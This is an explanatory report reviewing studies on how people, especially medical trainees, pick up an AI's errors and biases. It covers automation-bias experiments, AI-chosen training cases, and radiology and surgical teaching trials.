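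*Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars* (Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of choosing the rocks that learners studied. People who saw a broad range of each type were significantly better at classifying new specimens than people who concentrated on a small set. *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning* (Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel, 2017) changed the mix of examples that novices studied. Their performance on particular kinds of specimen within a type changed with the mix, in ways that a model of stored examples could predict. An average over the whole type would have hidden some of these changes.

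How much a missing example matters depends on what people remember. *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* tested whether people remember individual examples and judge new cases by their similarity to them, or remember only an average specimen of each type. Memory for individual examples explained the results far better, even though some of the experiments used large categories and a delay before the test, which should have favoured averages. Leaving out a few atypical examples would hardly change an average, but it leaves a trainee who has seen 5 atypical cases instead of 20 with fewer useful memories to draw on when the next one appears.

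People trained on a narrow set of examples can still learn to recognise things outside it. In *The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars*, participants practised recognising everyday objects over several days, with either one or four images of each object. Training with four images led to more improvement on new images of the same objects, but training with one also helped. People also improved considerably on objects they hadn't practised at all. A resident who has never seen a small collapsed lung may still recognise one because it resembles a large one.

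Studying more examples of the same narrow kind might make matters worse. Bayesian models of generalisation, which treat learning as updating probabilities, predict that people become more confident about a category's limits as they see more examples. Three typical cases leave open the possibility that the disease can look different, but after 200, a learner who takes the file for a fair sample has good reason to think it can't. This prediction is theoretical and assumes that the learner overlooks the filter, as many of Enke's participants did.

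Research on rocks also showed the limits of computing the best teaching set. In 2019, Nosofsky and colleagues used a model of memory to search for good training rocks. The model correctly predicted the benefit of variety, but learners departed from some of its other predictions. The researchers suspect that their measure of similarity understated how alike rocks of the same type look to people. A program can measure the similarity of lines directly, but for rocks or X-rays it has to rely on an imperfect description of what people see, so its choice of examples may be worse than its calculations suggest.

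Software can also select for variety directly. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) discusses criteria from dataset distillation, a field of machine learning in which researchers look for small sets of examples that can stand in for large ones.

The criteria in *What Makes a Good Example?* include diversity, which favours examples that differ from one another, and joint representativeness, which favours a set that resembles the category as a whole. Either could improve the teaching file in this section's opening example. A hospital could put all 20 atypical cases the AI found into a file of 200, which would bring their share back to 10%. But these are only the atypical cases the AI recognised, probably the ones that look most like typical disease. The other 80 are still among the "normal" examples, so no rule for choosing among the recognised cases can select them.

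## Do people keep an AI's errors once the AI is gone?

In several short experiments, people who had worked with a faulty AI kept making its characteristic mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. The AI answered every case and was always wrong about one kind, so the participants were in much the same position as the resident whose software labels small collapsed lungs "normal".

### An AI with one blind spot

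Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed people squares made of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells and called them tissue samples. Participants decided whether each sample came from a patient with Lindsay Syndrome, a made-up disease. Some participants learned that a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and the rest learned the opposite. The share of dark cells ranged from 20% to 80%. Everyone practised first and had to get at least five of the last six practice samples right.

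Some participants then received help from what they believed was an AI. The word "positive" or "negative" appeared above each sample, but the researchers had written these labels themselves. The labels were right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants who had learned that dark meant positive saw these ten negative samples labeled positive. The first ten labels were all correct, so people had time to start trusting the AI.

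In the first experiment, the 85 psychology students who saw the AI's labels misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten blind-spot samples, compared with 0.7 for the 84 who worked alone. This difference is automation bias, since the experiment tested only the AI's effect while its labels were visible.

The second experiment added a test without the AI. Of 199 people recruited online, 100 classified 60 samples with the AI's labels and 99 classified them alone. Both groups then classified 25 more samples with no labels. In the first 60 samples, the assisted group got 35% of the blind-spot samples wrong and the control group 6%. In the last 25, the assisted group got 18% of them wrong and the control group 5%.

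Samples with 60% dark cells make a good comparison because they are just as close to the dividing line and the AI labeled them correctly. In the final phase, the assisted group got 2% of these wrong and the control group 3%. After subtracting this difference, the extra harm on the blind spot was about 14 percentage points. If both groups had then checked this AI's work without seeing its labels first, the assisted group would have missed more than three times as many of its errors as the control group, though it would still have caught about four in five.

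In the third experiment, 197 participants each classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and the screen showed whether the AI was on. The 98 people who started with the AI got 37% of the blind-spot samples wrong while it was on and 33% wrong after it went off, a drop that was not statistically significant. The other 99 started alone and got 7% wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% once the AI came on. Practicing without the AI first did not protect people from its mistakes, contrary to what Vicente and Matute had expected.

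The AI's errors also affected how people classified samples it had never labeled. The test without the AI included five samples that had no correct answer because they had equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put an average of 2.9 of the five in the category the AI had wrongly given to the blind-spot samples, compared with 2.2 for the control group. In the third, the averages were 3.7 for people who had already used the AI and 2.7 for people who had not yet used it.

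In the second experiment, 58% of the assisted group said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, as did 81% of participants in the third. But someone can notice that an AI is sometimes wrong without working out which samples it gets wrong.

Participants also varied widely. In the third experiment, the error rate after the AI was turned off had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, which was larger than the average rate. Some participants probably repeated the AI's mistake almost every time, while many others rarely did. This difference would matter a great deal to an employer who relies on one or two overseers.

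### A new rule, or a slow return to careful looking?

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have learned a new rule from the labels, for example that a sample is negative only when light cells outnumber dark ones by a wide margin. Or they may have stopped looking closely while the AI supplied the answers, and needed time to start again. The first would be mis-skilling, which might last, but a short warm-up before an overseer starts work might be enough to fix the second.

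In the third experiment, people's error rate did not change significantly between the first and second halves of the phase without the AI. It should have fallen if they were slowly starting to look carefully again. The spread of errors to the evenly split samples also suggests that they had learned a rule.

The kinds of mistakes people made are further evidence. A careless person should misjudge samples with 60% dark cells about as often as samples with 40%. But after the AI was off, people who had used it got only 1–2% of the 60% samples wrong, compared with 18% or 33% of the 40% samples. A shifted dividing line would explain this. Someone who answers "positive" whenever at least 40% of the cells are dark will judge the 60% samples correctly, get the 40% samples wrong and call the evenly split ones positive.

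However, a learned rule doesn't explain all the errors. In the second experiment, the error rate fell by about half when the AI was turned off, so people had made many of their earlier errors simply by following the AI's label.

A third possibility is that participants deferred to the AI as a supposed expert, much as a resident might adopt a senior colleague's unexplained habit. Because the disease was invented, they may have thought the AI knew something about it that the simple rule left out.

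A better test would give people a rest, pay them for accurate answers and bring them back a week later. If their errors disappeared after the rest or the payment, the cause was probably inattention. If the errors remained a week later and people put the dividing line in the wrong place when asked to draw it, they had learned a rule. Researchers could also ask participants whether they believed the AI's labels or had just stopped checking them.

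### Would real trainees do the same?

Most of these participants had no medical training, and the rule they needed fit in one sentence. They also used the AI only briefly. A later version of the whole experiment took about 14 minutes on average. The test followed immediately, so it can't show whether the errors would have lasted until the next day. The AI only labeled the samples, and both groups saw the same ones, so the experiments are evidence about wrong labels, not about an AI's choice of cases.

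In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, the dermatologist Joseph Kvedar called the study's design "almost flawless" as psychology but said the study had very limited implications for physicians because it used neither trained professionals nor approved software. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute said the study's premise was inconsistent with medical imaging. The psychologist Lisa Fazio saw real novelty in the finding that people keep repeating an AI's bias after they stop using it.

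Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, then gave the task to 86 medical students in their first or third year. While the AI was on, the assisted half got 35% of the blind-spot samples wrong, compared with 1% for the control half. After the AI was turned off, the rates were 26% and 1%. The assisted students also put 76% of the evenly split samples in the AI's mistaken category, compared with 39% for the control group.

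On all the other samples, the students who had used the AI made slightly fewer errors than the control group once it was off (almost none, compared with 2%). Vicente and colleagues take this as a sign that people can also learn from an accurate AI. The benefit is less certain than the harm, because the significance tests appear to count every answer as a separate observation, although each student gave many. This makes a small difference look more reliable than it is, but the 25-point gap on the blind-spot samples is too large to explain that way.

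The earlier experiments used laypeople, but this result makes that a weaker reason to dismiss them. However, the students had no expertise in the disease because it was invented, so the study can't show whether real knowledge of X-rays would protect a radiologist from keeping an AI's errors.

The effect could be smaller in real trainees, because a resident sometimes finds out from a later scan that a reading was wrong, whereas the medical students received no feedback while they classified samples. It could also be larger, because the students had learned the correct rule before they used the AI, and a resident who learns from the AI's labels from the first day would not know that rule.

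### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

A supervisor could warn trainees that the AI may make errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with the same task.

In the first experiment, 175 students heard either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, only some of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never used the AI.

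| Experiment and group | Blind-spot samples wrong with the AI on | Wrong after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, warned participants made fewer of the AI's errors after it was turned off than participants who had used it without a warning, but the evidence for each result is weaker than it appears from the table. In the first experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off. The evidence is strongest in the second, where the warning significantly reduced errors over the whole experiment. In the third, the difference between 15% and 24% was not significant.

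Vicente and Matute base their case for the warning in the third experiment on comparisons with people who never used the AI. After the AI was turned off, only the unwarned AI users did significantly worse than that group. But the warned users' error rate was 15%, compared with 6% for people who never used the AI, and a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. While the AI was on, the warning hardly helped, and warned users got 32% of the blind-spot samples wrong, eight times the rate of people working alone.

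The warnings also did little to stop errors from spreading to new cases. In the first two experiments, warned and unwarned people classified the evenly split samples similarly. In the third, people who had used the AI favoured its mistaken category more than those who had not.

A general warning may not help much because people already know roughly how often the AI fails. In the first experiment, participants who had heard nothing about its accuracy estimated that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, when the true figure was 17%. They still repeated more of its errors than any other group. None of the warnings told people which samples the AI got wrong. That information would probably help an overseer more, but someone would have to find the blind spot first.

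### Picking up a slight tilt

An AI can also be slightly wrong in the same direction about everything. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but 50 participants called 53% of all the sets sad. They trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad.

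The program exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When a program can't find much of a pattern in noisy labels, it scores best by guessing the more common label. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the program on correct labels with 3% switched to "sad", and its bias was only 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it called every set sad. An AI trained on hurried human labels could turn a slight bias into a much larger one before any trainee sees its answers.

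Fifty new participants then judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. The share of their first answers that were "sad" rose gradually, from 51% in the first block of sets to 61% in the last. Because they gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for that set, they must have picked up the bias from its answers on earlier sets.

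Participants learned less from other people than from the AI. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements with a human partner, compared with 33% with the AI, and working with a human did not shift their first answers toward "sad". The human partners' answers were less biased toward "sad" than the AI's, which explains some of the difference, but the partner's label also had an effect. When the researchers presented the human answers as an AI's, the share of sets that participants called sad rose from 49% to 55%. When they presented the AI's answers as a human's, it rose from 51% to 55%.

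A second task compared systematic errors with scattered ones. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving right, again before they saw an algorithm's answer. One algorithm was always correct. Another gave answers about 25 percentage points too high on average. A third made errors of the same average size, but in both directions.

After working with the tilted algorithm, 120 participants overestimated by an average of 2.7 points, up from 0.6 when they worked alone. The algorithm with scattered errors produced no significant tilt, so people picked up the consistent direction of the tilted algorithm's errors. The accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. In a follow-up, 50 people worked for longer with only the tilted algorithm and overestimated by an average of 5 points, about a fifth of the algorithm's own error.

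Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had changed their answers by similar amounts. A trainee who is asked whether an AI has shaped their judgment may therefore answer honestly but incorrectly.

In both tasks, the AI kept answering between the participants' own judgments, and there was no later phase without it. The results therefore show that people learn an AI's bias, but not whether they keep it once the AI is gone. Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed to find out how long the effect lasts.

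Their last experiment did remove the AI before the test, and it comes closest of these studies to AI-selected examples. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, for photographs of financial managers. White men made up 85% of the results, although men of any race hold only about 44% of such jobs in the United States. Participants looked at these images three at a time, for a second and a half. Before and after, they saw photographs of six real people of different races and sexes and picked the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager.

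The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28% to 27%. Participants received no labels or advice, only a skewed set of examples that they knew an AI had made. But the test came right after the images, and the question had no correct answer for each set of photographs. The experiment shows that a skewed sample can change what people expect, as selection neglect would predict, but it doesn't show that they become worse at recognising anything.

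### The nurse who could predict the model

A case from The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto suggests that something similar can happen at work over several years. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner, runs a clinic there for children with hydronephrosis, in which a urinary tract blockage affects the kidney. She reads kidney ultrasounds almost daily and decides which children need an invasive nuclear scan to check whether the kidney is obstructed.

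Rickard also oversaw an AI model that predicted how severe each case was. The model was in a silent trial, meaning it ran on current patients but its predictions did not guide their care. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, Rickard found she could anticipate how the model would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

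Kwong and colleagues, who described the case in *NEJM AI* in 2024, call this induced belief revision. In one form they describe, a clinician develops an unconscious intuition while collecting and labeling data for a model. In the other, the clinician learns to anticipate the model's predictions after seeing many of its inputs and outputs. Either can change the clinician's decisions even when the AI is not in use.

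The change seems to have been good, since fewer children had an invasive test, but the lower scan rate is an improvement only if the clinic still finds the obstructed kidneys. The evidence also comes from one clinician, with no control group. SickKids attributes the improvement to the model and says that Rickard made no other changes to her practice, but three more years of reading ultrasounds might have made her more selective anyway.

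The case shows how a clinician could inherit a model's errors without anyone intending to use the model for teaching. If the model had underestimated one kind of obstruction, a clinician who had learned to judge cases as it did might have stopped sending children with that obstruction for scans. Nobody identified a blind spot in the model and tested Rickard on it, so the case doesn't show that this happened.

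Such learning would also undermine the silent trial, which is meant to observe a model before it affects care. If clinicians start to think like the model during the trial, their agreement with it is no longer independent evidence that it is right. Rickard's team suggests limiting how much clinicians see of a model, especially where one person provides most of the care. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the team also hopes to use the tool in communities that may have no urology expert. Staff there would have fewer colleagues who could notice a mistake they had picked up.

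### What Go players learned from AI

The board game Go offers evidence on a much larger scale. Shin and colleagues (2023) compared human players' strategies before and after the arrival of AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals. Vicente and colleagues summarise the study as finding that players' decisions became more accurate and more creative, as if they had learned by imitating the AI.

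This is a better test of lasting learning than a 14-minute task with coloured cells, because serious players study for years and then compete without the program's help. It also shows that the process by which people inherit an AI's errors can be very useful, because people who learn from a strong AI also absorb its strengths. In a game where the program is usually right, they will usually gain. But the comparison is between two periods, so other changes in how people trained may have contributed.

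Better average play could still hide a weakness picked up from the programs, just as the overall score of the hypothetical radiologist trained on AI-selected cases hid one. To find out, researchers would need a type of position that strong programs reliably misjudge but people can work out by careful analysis. They could then use these positions to compare players who had trained mainly with AI with equally strong players who had not, as the ideal experiment does with radiology trainees.

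Ordinary game records would be a poor substitute. If both players had learned from the same programs, both might miss the mistake or not know how to exploit it, so players would seldom lose because of it. If the researchers used one of those programs to grade the moves, the program would rate the shared mistake as good play.

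## What happens when an AI chooses what medical trainees practise?

At McGill University in Montreal, an algorithm chose what medical students should work on, whereas in the experiments with coloured squares the AI only labelled samples that researchers had chosen. Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) studied 46 students who practised removing a brain tumour on a virtual reality simulator, in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*. The simulator recorded the instruments and the tumour 50 times a second, and the researchers could calculate 270 measures of skill from such recordings. An algorithm had picked the four most closely associated with expertise: the rate of bleeding, the greatest force from the non-dominant hand, the greatest acceleration of that hand, and the distance between the tips of the two instruments.

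Every student did the operation five times. After each attempt, an AI tutor gave 23 of them feedback on the four measures, with short videos of good and poor technique. The other 23 received no feedback. Fourteen neurosurgeons did the same operation to set a standard.

The tutored students reached the surgeons' standard on the four measures. The researchers then checked 180 of the 270 measures for changes between the first and fifth attempts. Fifty-two measures outside the curriculum changed significantly in the tutored group but not in the control group.

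The table compares the two groups on five untaught measures at the fifth attempt. The tutored students finished significantly lower than the controls on all five. Lower values are better for the first two measures and worse for the other three.

| Untaught measure | Gap between the groups, as a share of the surgeons' average | Where the tutored students finished |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of damage to healthy brain tissue | 76% | At the surgeons' standard |
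| Greatest distance between the instruments during tumour removal | 97% | At the surgeons' standard |
| Speed of the dominant hand | 48% | Below the surgeons' standard |
| Acceleration of the dominant hand | 35% | Below the surgeons' standard |
| Rate of tumour removal | 32% | Below the surgeons' standard |

With practice, the controls removed the tumour faster but also damaged more healthy tissue. The tutored students did less damage and didn't get significantly faster. Fazlollahi and colleagues point out that the tutor's advice was always to use less force and acceleration, and came only after each operation. Students who hear this every time may become gentler throughout the operation, even with the hand the tutor never mentioned. A human instructor could have told them when to speed up, and the McGill group later ran a trial that combined the AI with human instructors.

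The way the algorithm chose its targets may also have contributed. It selected measures that distinguish surgeons from students, and such measures aren't always good training goals. Over years of operating, surgeons develop both a steady non-dominant hand and a quick, efficient dominant one. Because the two usually occur together in the data, an algorithm can identify surgeons using only the steadiness of the non-dominant hand. A student who trains only that hand may become steadier without becoming quick and efficient with the dominant one. All four targets depended on the non-dominant hand, and none measured how quickly the tumour was removed.

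The researchers did not correct for running 180 tests, because they were afraid of missing real effects. About nine tests would have come out significant by chance even if nothing had changed. The 52 significant results far exceed that, but they don't represent 52 separate skills. Half of the measures cover the whole operation and half cover only the tumour removal, so a single habit, such as moving the dominant hand slowly, can count twice.

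It isn't clear that the students lost anything important, either. Experts who didn't know which students had used the tutor gave the tutored group higher marks overall and for economy of movement. Movements that the simulator recorded as slow may have looked controlled to a surgeon. Working slowly and safely may also be right for someone at the start of medical school, if speed comes later. The study compared only the first and fifth attempts, so it can't show whether it does.

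The study also can't show whether a human teacher who concentrated on four points would have caused the same side effects, because the control group had no teaching. An earlier trial had compared the AI tutor with experts who taught remotely, but it did not examine the untaught measures. The study is good evidence that training on a few AI-chosen targets can change skills that nobody is checking, though it isn't a case of inheritance, because the students didn't copy an error from the algorithm. The researchers noticed the side effects because the simulator recorded everything, whereas an exam on the four targets would have shown a complete success.

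### Trials in which AI-based teaching helped

Most trials comparing AI-based teaching with ordinary study favour the AI. In the trials below, people picked the cases and the AI added labels, descriptions or highlights, so these trials mainly test the effect of AI explanations on learners.

In *The application of computer-aided diagnosis in Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System* (2024), 12 residents at a hospital in Ningbo, China, learned to grade breast lumps on ultrasound by how likely they were to be cancer. Each resident spent 20 hours over a month on the same 100 cases. Four studied alone with experts' written reports, and four used software that described and graded each lump. The other four had about three hours of teaching from experts and otherwise studied alone. On a final test of 50 new cases, those who studied alone averaged 38 out of 100, those with the software averaged 52,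 and those with a teacher averaged 54.

The software did almost as well as the experts and took much less of their time, although groups of four are too small to rule out a sizeable difference. The residents were also well protected from its mistakes, because they saw the pathology results for the cases they studied and two senior radiologists had reviewed the software's descriptions beforehand. Each resident's score was the share of cases on which they agreed with the experts, with no separate score for lumps that the software got wrong.

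A larger trial had a similar result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, describe a multicentre study in which residents learned to diagnose thyroid nodules (lumps in the thyroid gland) on ultrasound over 18 months. Residents with AI-assisted training and those with specialty training both became more accurate than residents with conventional training. The study lasted much longer than most of its kind, but they again report overall accuracy, which could hide a weakness on the cases the AI gets wrong.

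*Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to testing whether trainees inherit an AI's blind spots, because the AI's highlights were the only guidance during practice and the students took the final test without them. Thirty medical students in Taiwan first read 100 pelvic X-rays. A week later, half of them read another 100 on which an AI had highlighted suspected fractures, while the other half had no extra session. A week after that, everyone read 100 new X-rays unaided. The AI group's accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points, from 75.7% to 84.9%, and the control group's by 2.8 points, from 75.9% to 78.7%.

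The AI group improved significantly more than the control group, but the two groups' final scores didn't differ significantly. The AI group had also practised on 100 more X-rays, which may explain some of the benefit.

Cheng and colleagues did not report separate results for X-rays that the AI misread, but their figures allow a rough check. In an earlier test on 50 fractured and 50 normal hips, the AI was right 91% of the time and found 98% of the fractures, so it missed one fracture and raised eight false alarms. If students had picked up its tendency to see fractures that weren't there, their own false alarms should have increased. Instead, they fell from 26% of normal X-rays before training to 17% after, about the same as in the control group. This is mildly reassuring, although the students' remaining false alarms could have been on the same kinds of X-ray as the AI's.

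### When the AI helps to write the answer key

A test can also hide an AI's blind spot if its answer key relies on the AI. Lyu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-based graded training of pulmonary nodules*, taught 18 trainees to find lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers, on CT scans. Six students learned in the usual way. Six other students and six residents read each scan themselves before looking at an AI's findings. Over seven weeks, the trainees took unaided tests on 420 scans containing 1,057 nodules.

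The AI-taught students found 90% of the solid nodules, compared with 79% for the students taught in the usual way. For pure ground-glass nodules, which look like faint haze, the figures were 78% and 64%. The AI-taught students did slightly worse on mixed ground-glass nodules, which are hazy with a solid part. They found 47 of the 53, and the other students found 49, but that difference is too small to mean much.

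Two experienced doctors made the answer key by marking the nodules while referring to the AI's results. The diagnosis came from pathology findings if the patient had had surgery or a biopsy, and otherwise from the doctors' opinion. A nodule that both the AI and the doctors missed wasn't in the key, so a student who found it would have lost marks for a false alarm. The test was therefore least able to detect errors on the nodules where an inherited blind spot would show.

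The trial's data could still show whether the AI-taught students were more likely than the other students to miss the nodules that the AI missed. On its own, the AI found 95.3% of nodules, so if it did equally well on these scans, it missed about 50 of the 1,057. Someone who had not seen the AI's results would first need to mark the scans again. The hip-fracture trial could provide similar evidence if its researchers ran the AI on the final test and compared its mistakes with the students'. Neither analysis would need a new group of trainees.

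Li and colleagues similarly recommend that future trials compare AI-trained and conventionally trained groups on new cases without AI support, and measure how often learners correctly override the AI's errors.

AI-based teaching doesn't always help. Shaw, Henning and Webster (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, reviewed 42 studies published between 2010 and 2022. Only three were about radiology. In one of these, medical students who had used a chest X-ray AI during a first test did not do significantly better on a second test without it. Thirty of the 42 studies were about surgical skills, and most of those tested whether an AI could distinguish experts from novices, which doesn't show that anybody learned from it.

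### Teaching with an AI's contradictions

An AI's mistakes can also be teaching material. In *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*, Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used software that sometimes graded the same thyroid nodule differently when given images from different angles. Fifty-two residents in Zhengzhou, China, had a 90-minute lesson on the same 20 cases with the same instructor. For half of them, the instructor showed the software's results for each view and asked why they might differ, which view was most representative and what the final grade should be. These residents learned to question the software's answer.

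Right after the lesson, these residents graded an average of 14.2 of 20 new nodules correctly, compared with 12.5 for the residents who had the ordinary lesson. They gave these answers before seeing any AI results. Four weeks later, the averages were 12.5 and 11.7, and the difference was no longer significant. The tests included nodules on which the software gave contradictory results, but the accuracy score combined all 20 cases.

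The difference in agreement lasted longer. After four weeks, residents who had studied the contradictions still gave more similar answers to one another than the other residents did (0.78 compared with 0.69, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). Hospitals usually want doctors to agree, but if a group agrees more without being clearly more accurate, its members may also share more of their wrong answers. Fu and colleagues attribute the benefits to the structured lesson as a whole, not to the AI's contradictions alone, and the contradictions alone may not explain this possible drawback either.

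### Practising on images that an AI made

In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the AI even more control over the material by having it create the images. Their program takes a real chest X-ray, estimates the underlying features that produced it, changes the diagnosis and generates a new image of how the same patient's chest might look with pneumonia, with fluid around the lung (a pleural effusion) or with neither. A learner can then see what the disease changes while the rest of the anatomy stays the same, which isn't possible when comparing different patients.

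In an online study, 26 medical students and 16 doctors looked at a real X-ray and chose which of two altered versions showed a particular condition. Their accuracy rose by 6.8% between the first and second halves of the task. The study had no control group and no later test on real X-rays, so they may have learned to recognise disease, or just got used to the task and the way the program draws disease. In another part of the study, they read real X-rays more accurately than generated ones, so skill with one kind may not fully carry over to the other.

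The study had no diagnostic AI whose mistakes participants could copy, and it did not test them on signs that the program draws badly, which is where a blind spot would enter. If the program has never learned to draw a small sign of pneumonia, every generated case that learners practise on will lack it. Another model checks whether the images are medically plausible, but it could have the same gap. The researchers also left out patients who had both pneumonia and an effusion, although the two often occur together, so nobody practised on the combination.

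Synthetic images could also fill gaps. A teacher who knows that a file has no examples of small collapsed lungs could ask the program for fifty images of them, provided it can draw them and a radiologist checks the results against real scans.

### How software assigns patients to residents

Residents ordinarily see whichever patients come in while they are on duty. *Artificial Intelligence for Personalised Ophthalmology Residency Training* (Muntean, Groza and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed to share cases more evenly at an eye clinic in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. The plan was for about 1,000 patients and 10 residents a year.

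A technician photographs the back of the patient's eye. A model then suggests a diagnosis from a list of 19 categories, including "normal", and rates how difficult the case is. An expert checks the diagnosis, and a set of rules picks the resident who most needs the case, such as the one who has seen the fewest like it. The resident examines the patient, and the expert grades their work and records the correct diagnosis. Each resident should see at least three cases in every category over the year, and gets more cases in the categories they have trouble with. If too few patients come in, the system uses archived photographs.

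The model has a clear blind spot for mild diabetic retinopathy, early damage to the retina from diabetes. Most of the images it misclassifies show this condition, and it calls them normal. Sometimes they differ from normal images only by a single microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Muntean and colleagues argue that such errors won't stop residents from seeing every condition, because the expert corrects the system's record of what each resident has seen. This deals with wrong labels, but the blind spot can still affect the training in other ways.

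One way trainees can inherit the model's blind spots is through its categories. The model groups all four stages of diabetic retinopathy into one category, so a resident could meet the target by seeing three severe cases and never see a mild one. The resident's record would be correct but would not show that gap.

The difficulty rating is another. Half of it comes from how sure the model is. For every category, the model gives a probability p, and it diagnoses any category with a p of at least 0.5. This part of the rating is

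s + the sum of (1 − p) over the categories it diagnoses + the sum of p over the others

where s is 1 if the model diagnoses more than one category and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model looks at a photograph of mild retinopathy and gives "normal" a probability of 0.95 and retinopathy 0.04. If the other probabilities are zero, the result is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, which is very low. If it had correctly diagnosed retinopathy with a probability of 0.60 and given "normal" 0.35, the result would be 0.75. The model therefore rates its confident mistakes as easier than its hesitant successes.

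The other half of the rating compares the photograph with the nine most similar ones in the archive. If all nine have the diagnosis that the model chose, the case counts as easy. A mild case that the model classifies as normal will probably be most similar to normal photographs, so this half is unlikely to correct the first.

The model's difficulty rating affects the resident's grade. A resident gets 1 to 5 points for the examination, plus 1 for an easy case, 3 for a medium one or 5 for a difficult one, and needs at least 7 in each category. A perfect examination of a case the model rates as easy earns only 6. A resident who spots the one microaneurysm the model missed would therefore get no credit towards the target unless the expert corrects the difficulty rating as well as the diagnosis. Residents would have little reason to look for the cases in which a future overseer of this model would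 be most needed.

Residents practise rare diseases last. The researchers started with 39 categories and dropped 17 that had too few images to train the model. Residents see archive photographs from those 17 only after meeting their other targets. However, when a patient comes in with a condition outside the list, the system shows the photograph to every resident.

The system is still a prototype. Muntean and colleagues plan to follow 10 to 15 residents for a year and compare them with residents outside the programme. This pilot could come close to the ideal experiment if it assigned residents at random and its final exam included cases of mild retinopathy that the model had called normal.

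### Don't human teachers leave gaps too?

Medical training already has gaps, and an AI that shares cases well could close some of them. Critics have long complained that dermatology textbooks show mostly light skin. Muntean and colleagues built their system because some residents see a much narrower range of patients than others, and some hospitals can't offer every subspecialty.

Suppose a clinic has 10 residents and sees 10 patients with a rare disease in a year. If patients go to residents at random, some residents will see two or three cases and others none. The table shows the average number of residents who would never see the disease under different arrangements.

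| How patients reach residents | Residents out of 10 who never see the disease |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 |
| Software shares out all patients and recognises all 10 cases | 0 |
| Software shares out all patients but recognises only 4 of the cases | 3.2 |
| Software recognises 4 of the cases and sends residents only those | 6 |

Software that recognises the disease gives every resident a case. Software with a blind spot for the disease does hardly better than chance, but it does no harm as long as the patients it misreads still go to some resident. If a hospital saves time by sending residents only the patients the software flags as interesting, the six cases it labelled normal never reach any resident, and residents are worse off than if nobody had chosen for them.

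Cervical screening would be a good place to look for this kind of harm, because machines have long chosen which parts of a slide a technologist examines. Researchers could ask technologists who learned the job that way to search whole slides without the machine, and compare them with a group who learned on whole slides. The test should include slides with abnormal cells outside the areas the machine had chosen.

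An AI is most likely to widen the range of cases trainees see when people decide what that range should include and the diagnoses don't come from the AI. A hospital could list the variants that residents must be able to recognise, find examples through biopsies or later scans, and use software to determine which variants each resident still needs to see. Li and colleagues describe proposals for AI that analyses a trainee's mistakes and picks cases from a large pool to fill the gaps. This could work very well if a biopsy or an expert identifies the mistakes. If the AI identifies them, it will miss those that come from a blind spot it shares with the resident, who will then appear to need no more practice on those cases.

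The gaps left by human teachers also vary from one teacher or hospital to another. A resident who never saw a small collapsed lung in training may work with a colleague who trained elsewhere and saw several, and who can point one out. If both hospitals used the same model to build their teaching files, both residents could have the same gap. When that model later drafts their reports, the gap will match the model's errors. A human teacher's gaps would match those errors only by coincidence or if the model had learned from the same narrow material. For example, a skin-disease model trained on textbook photographs of light skin would probably struggle with the same patients as a doctor who had learned from those textbooks.

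## Can medical trainees catch an AI that is wrong?

An overseer usually sees the AI's answer and has to notice when it is wrong. Several trials have put medical students, residents and doctors in that position. These trials measure automation bias, because participants had the AI's advice while they answered. They can't show whether people would keep making the AI's mistakes without it, as participants did in the experiments with coloured squares. Only a Polish study of colonoscopy tested people without the AI after they had started working with it, and its participants were experienced doctors.

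### A convincing case for the wrong answer

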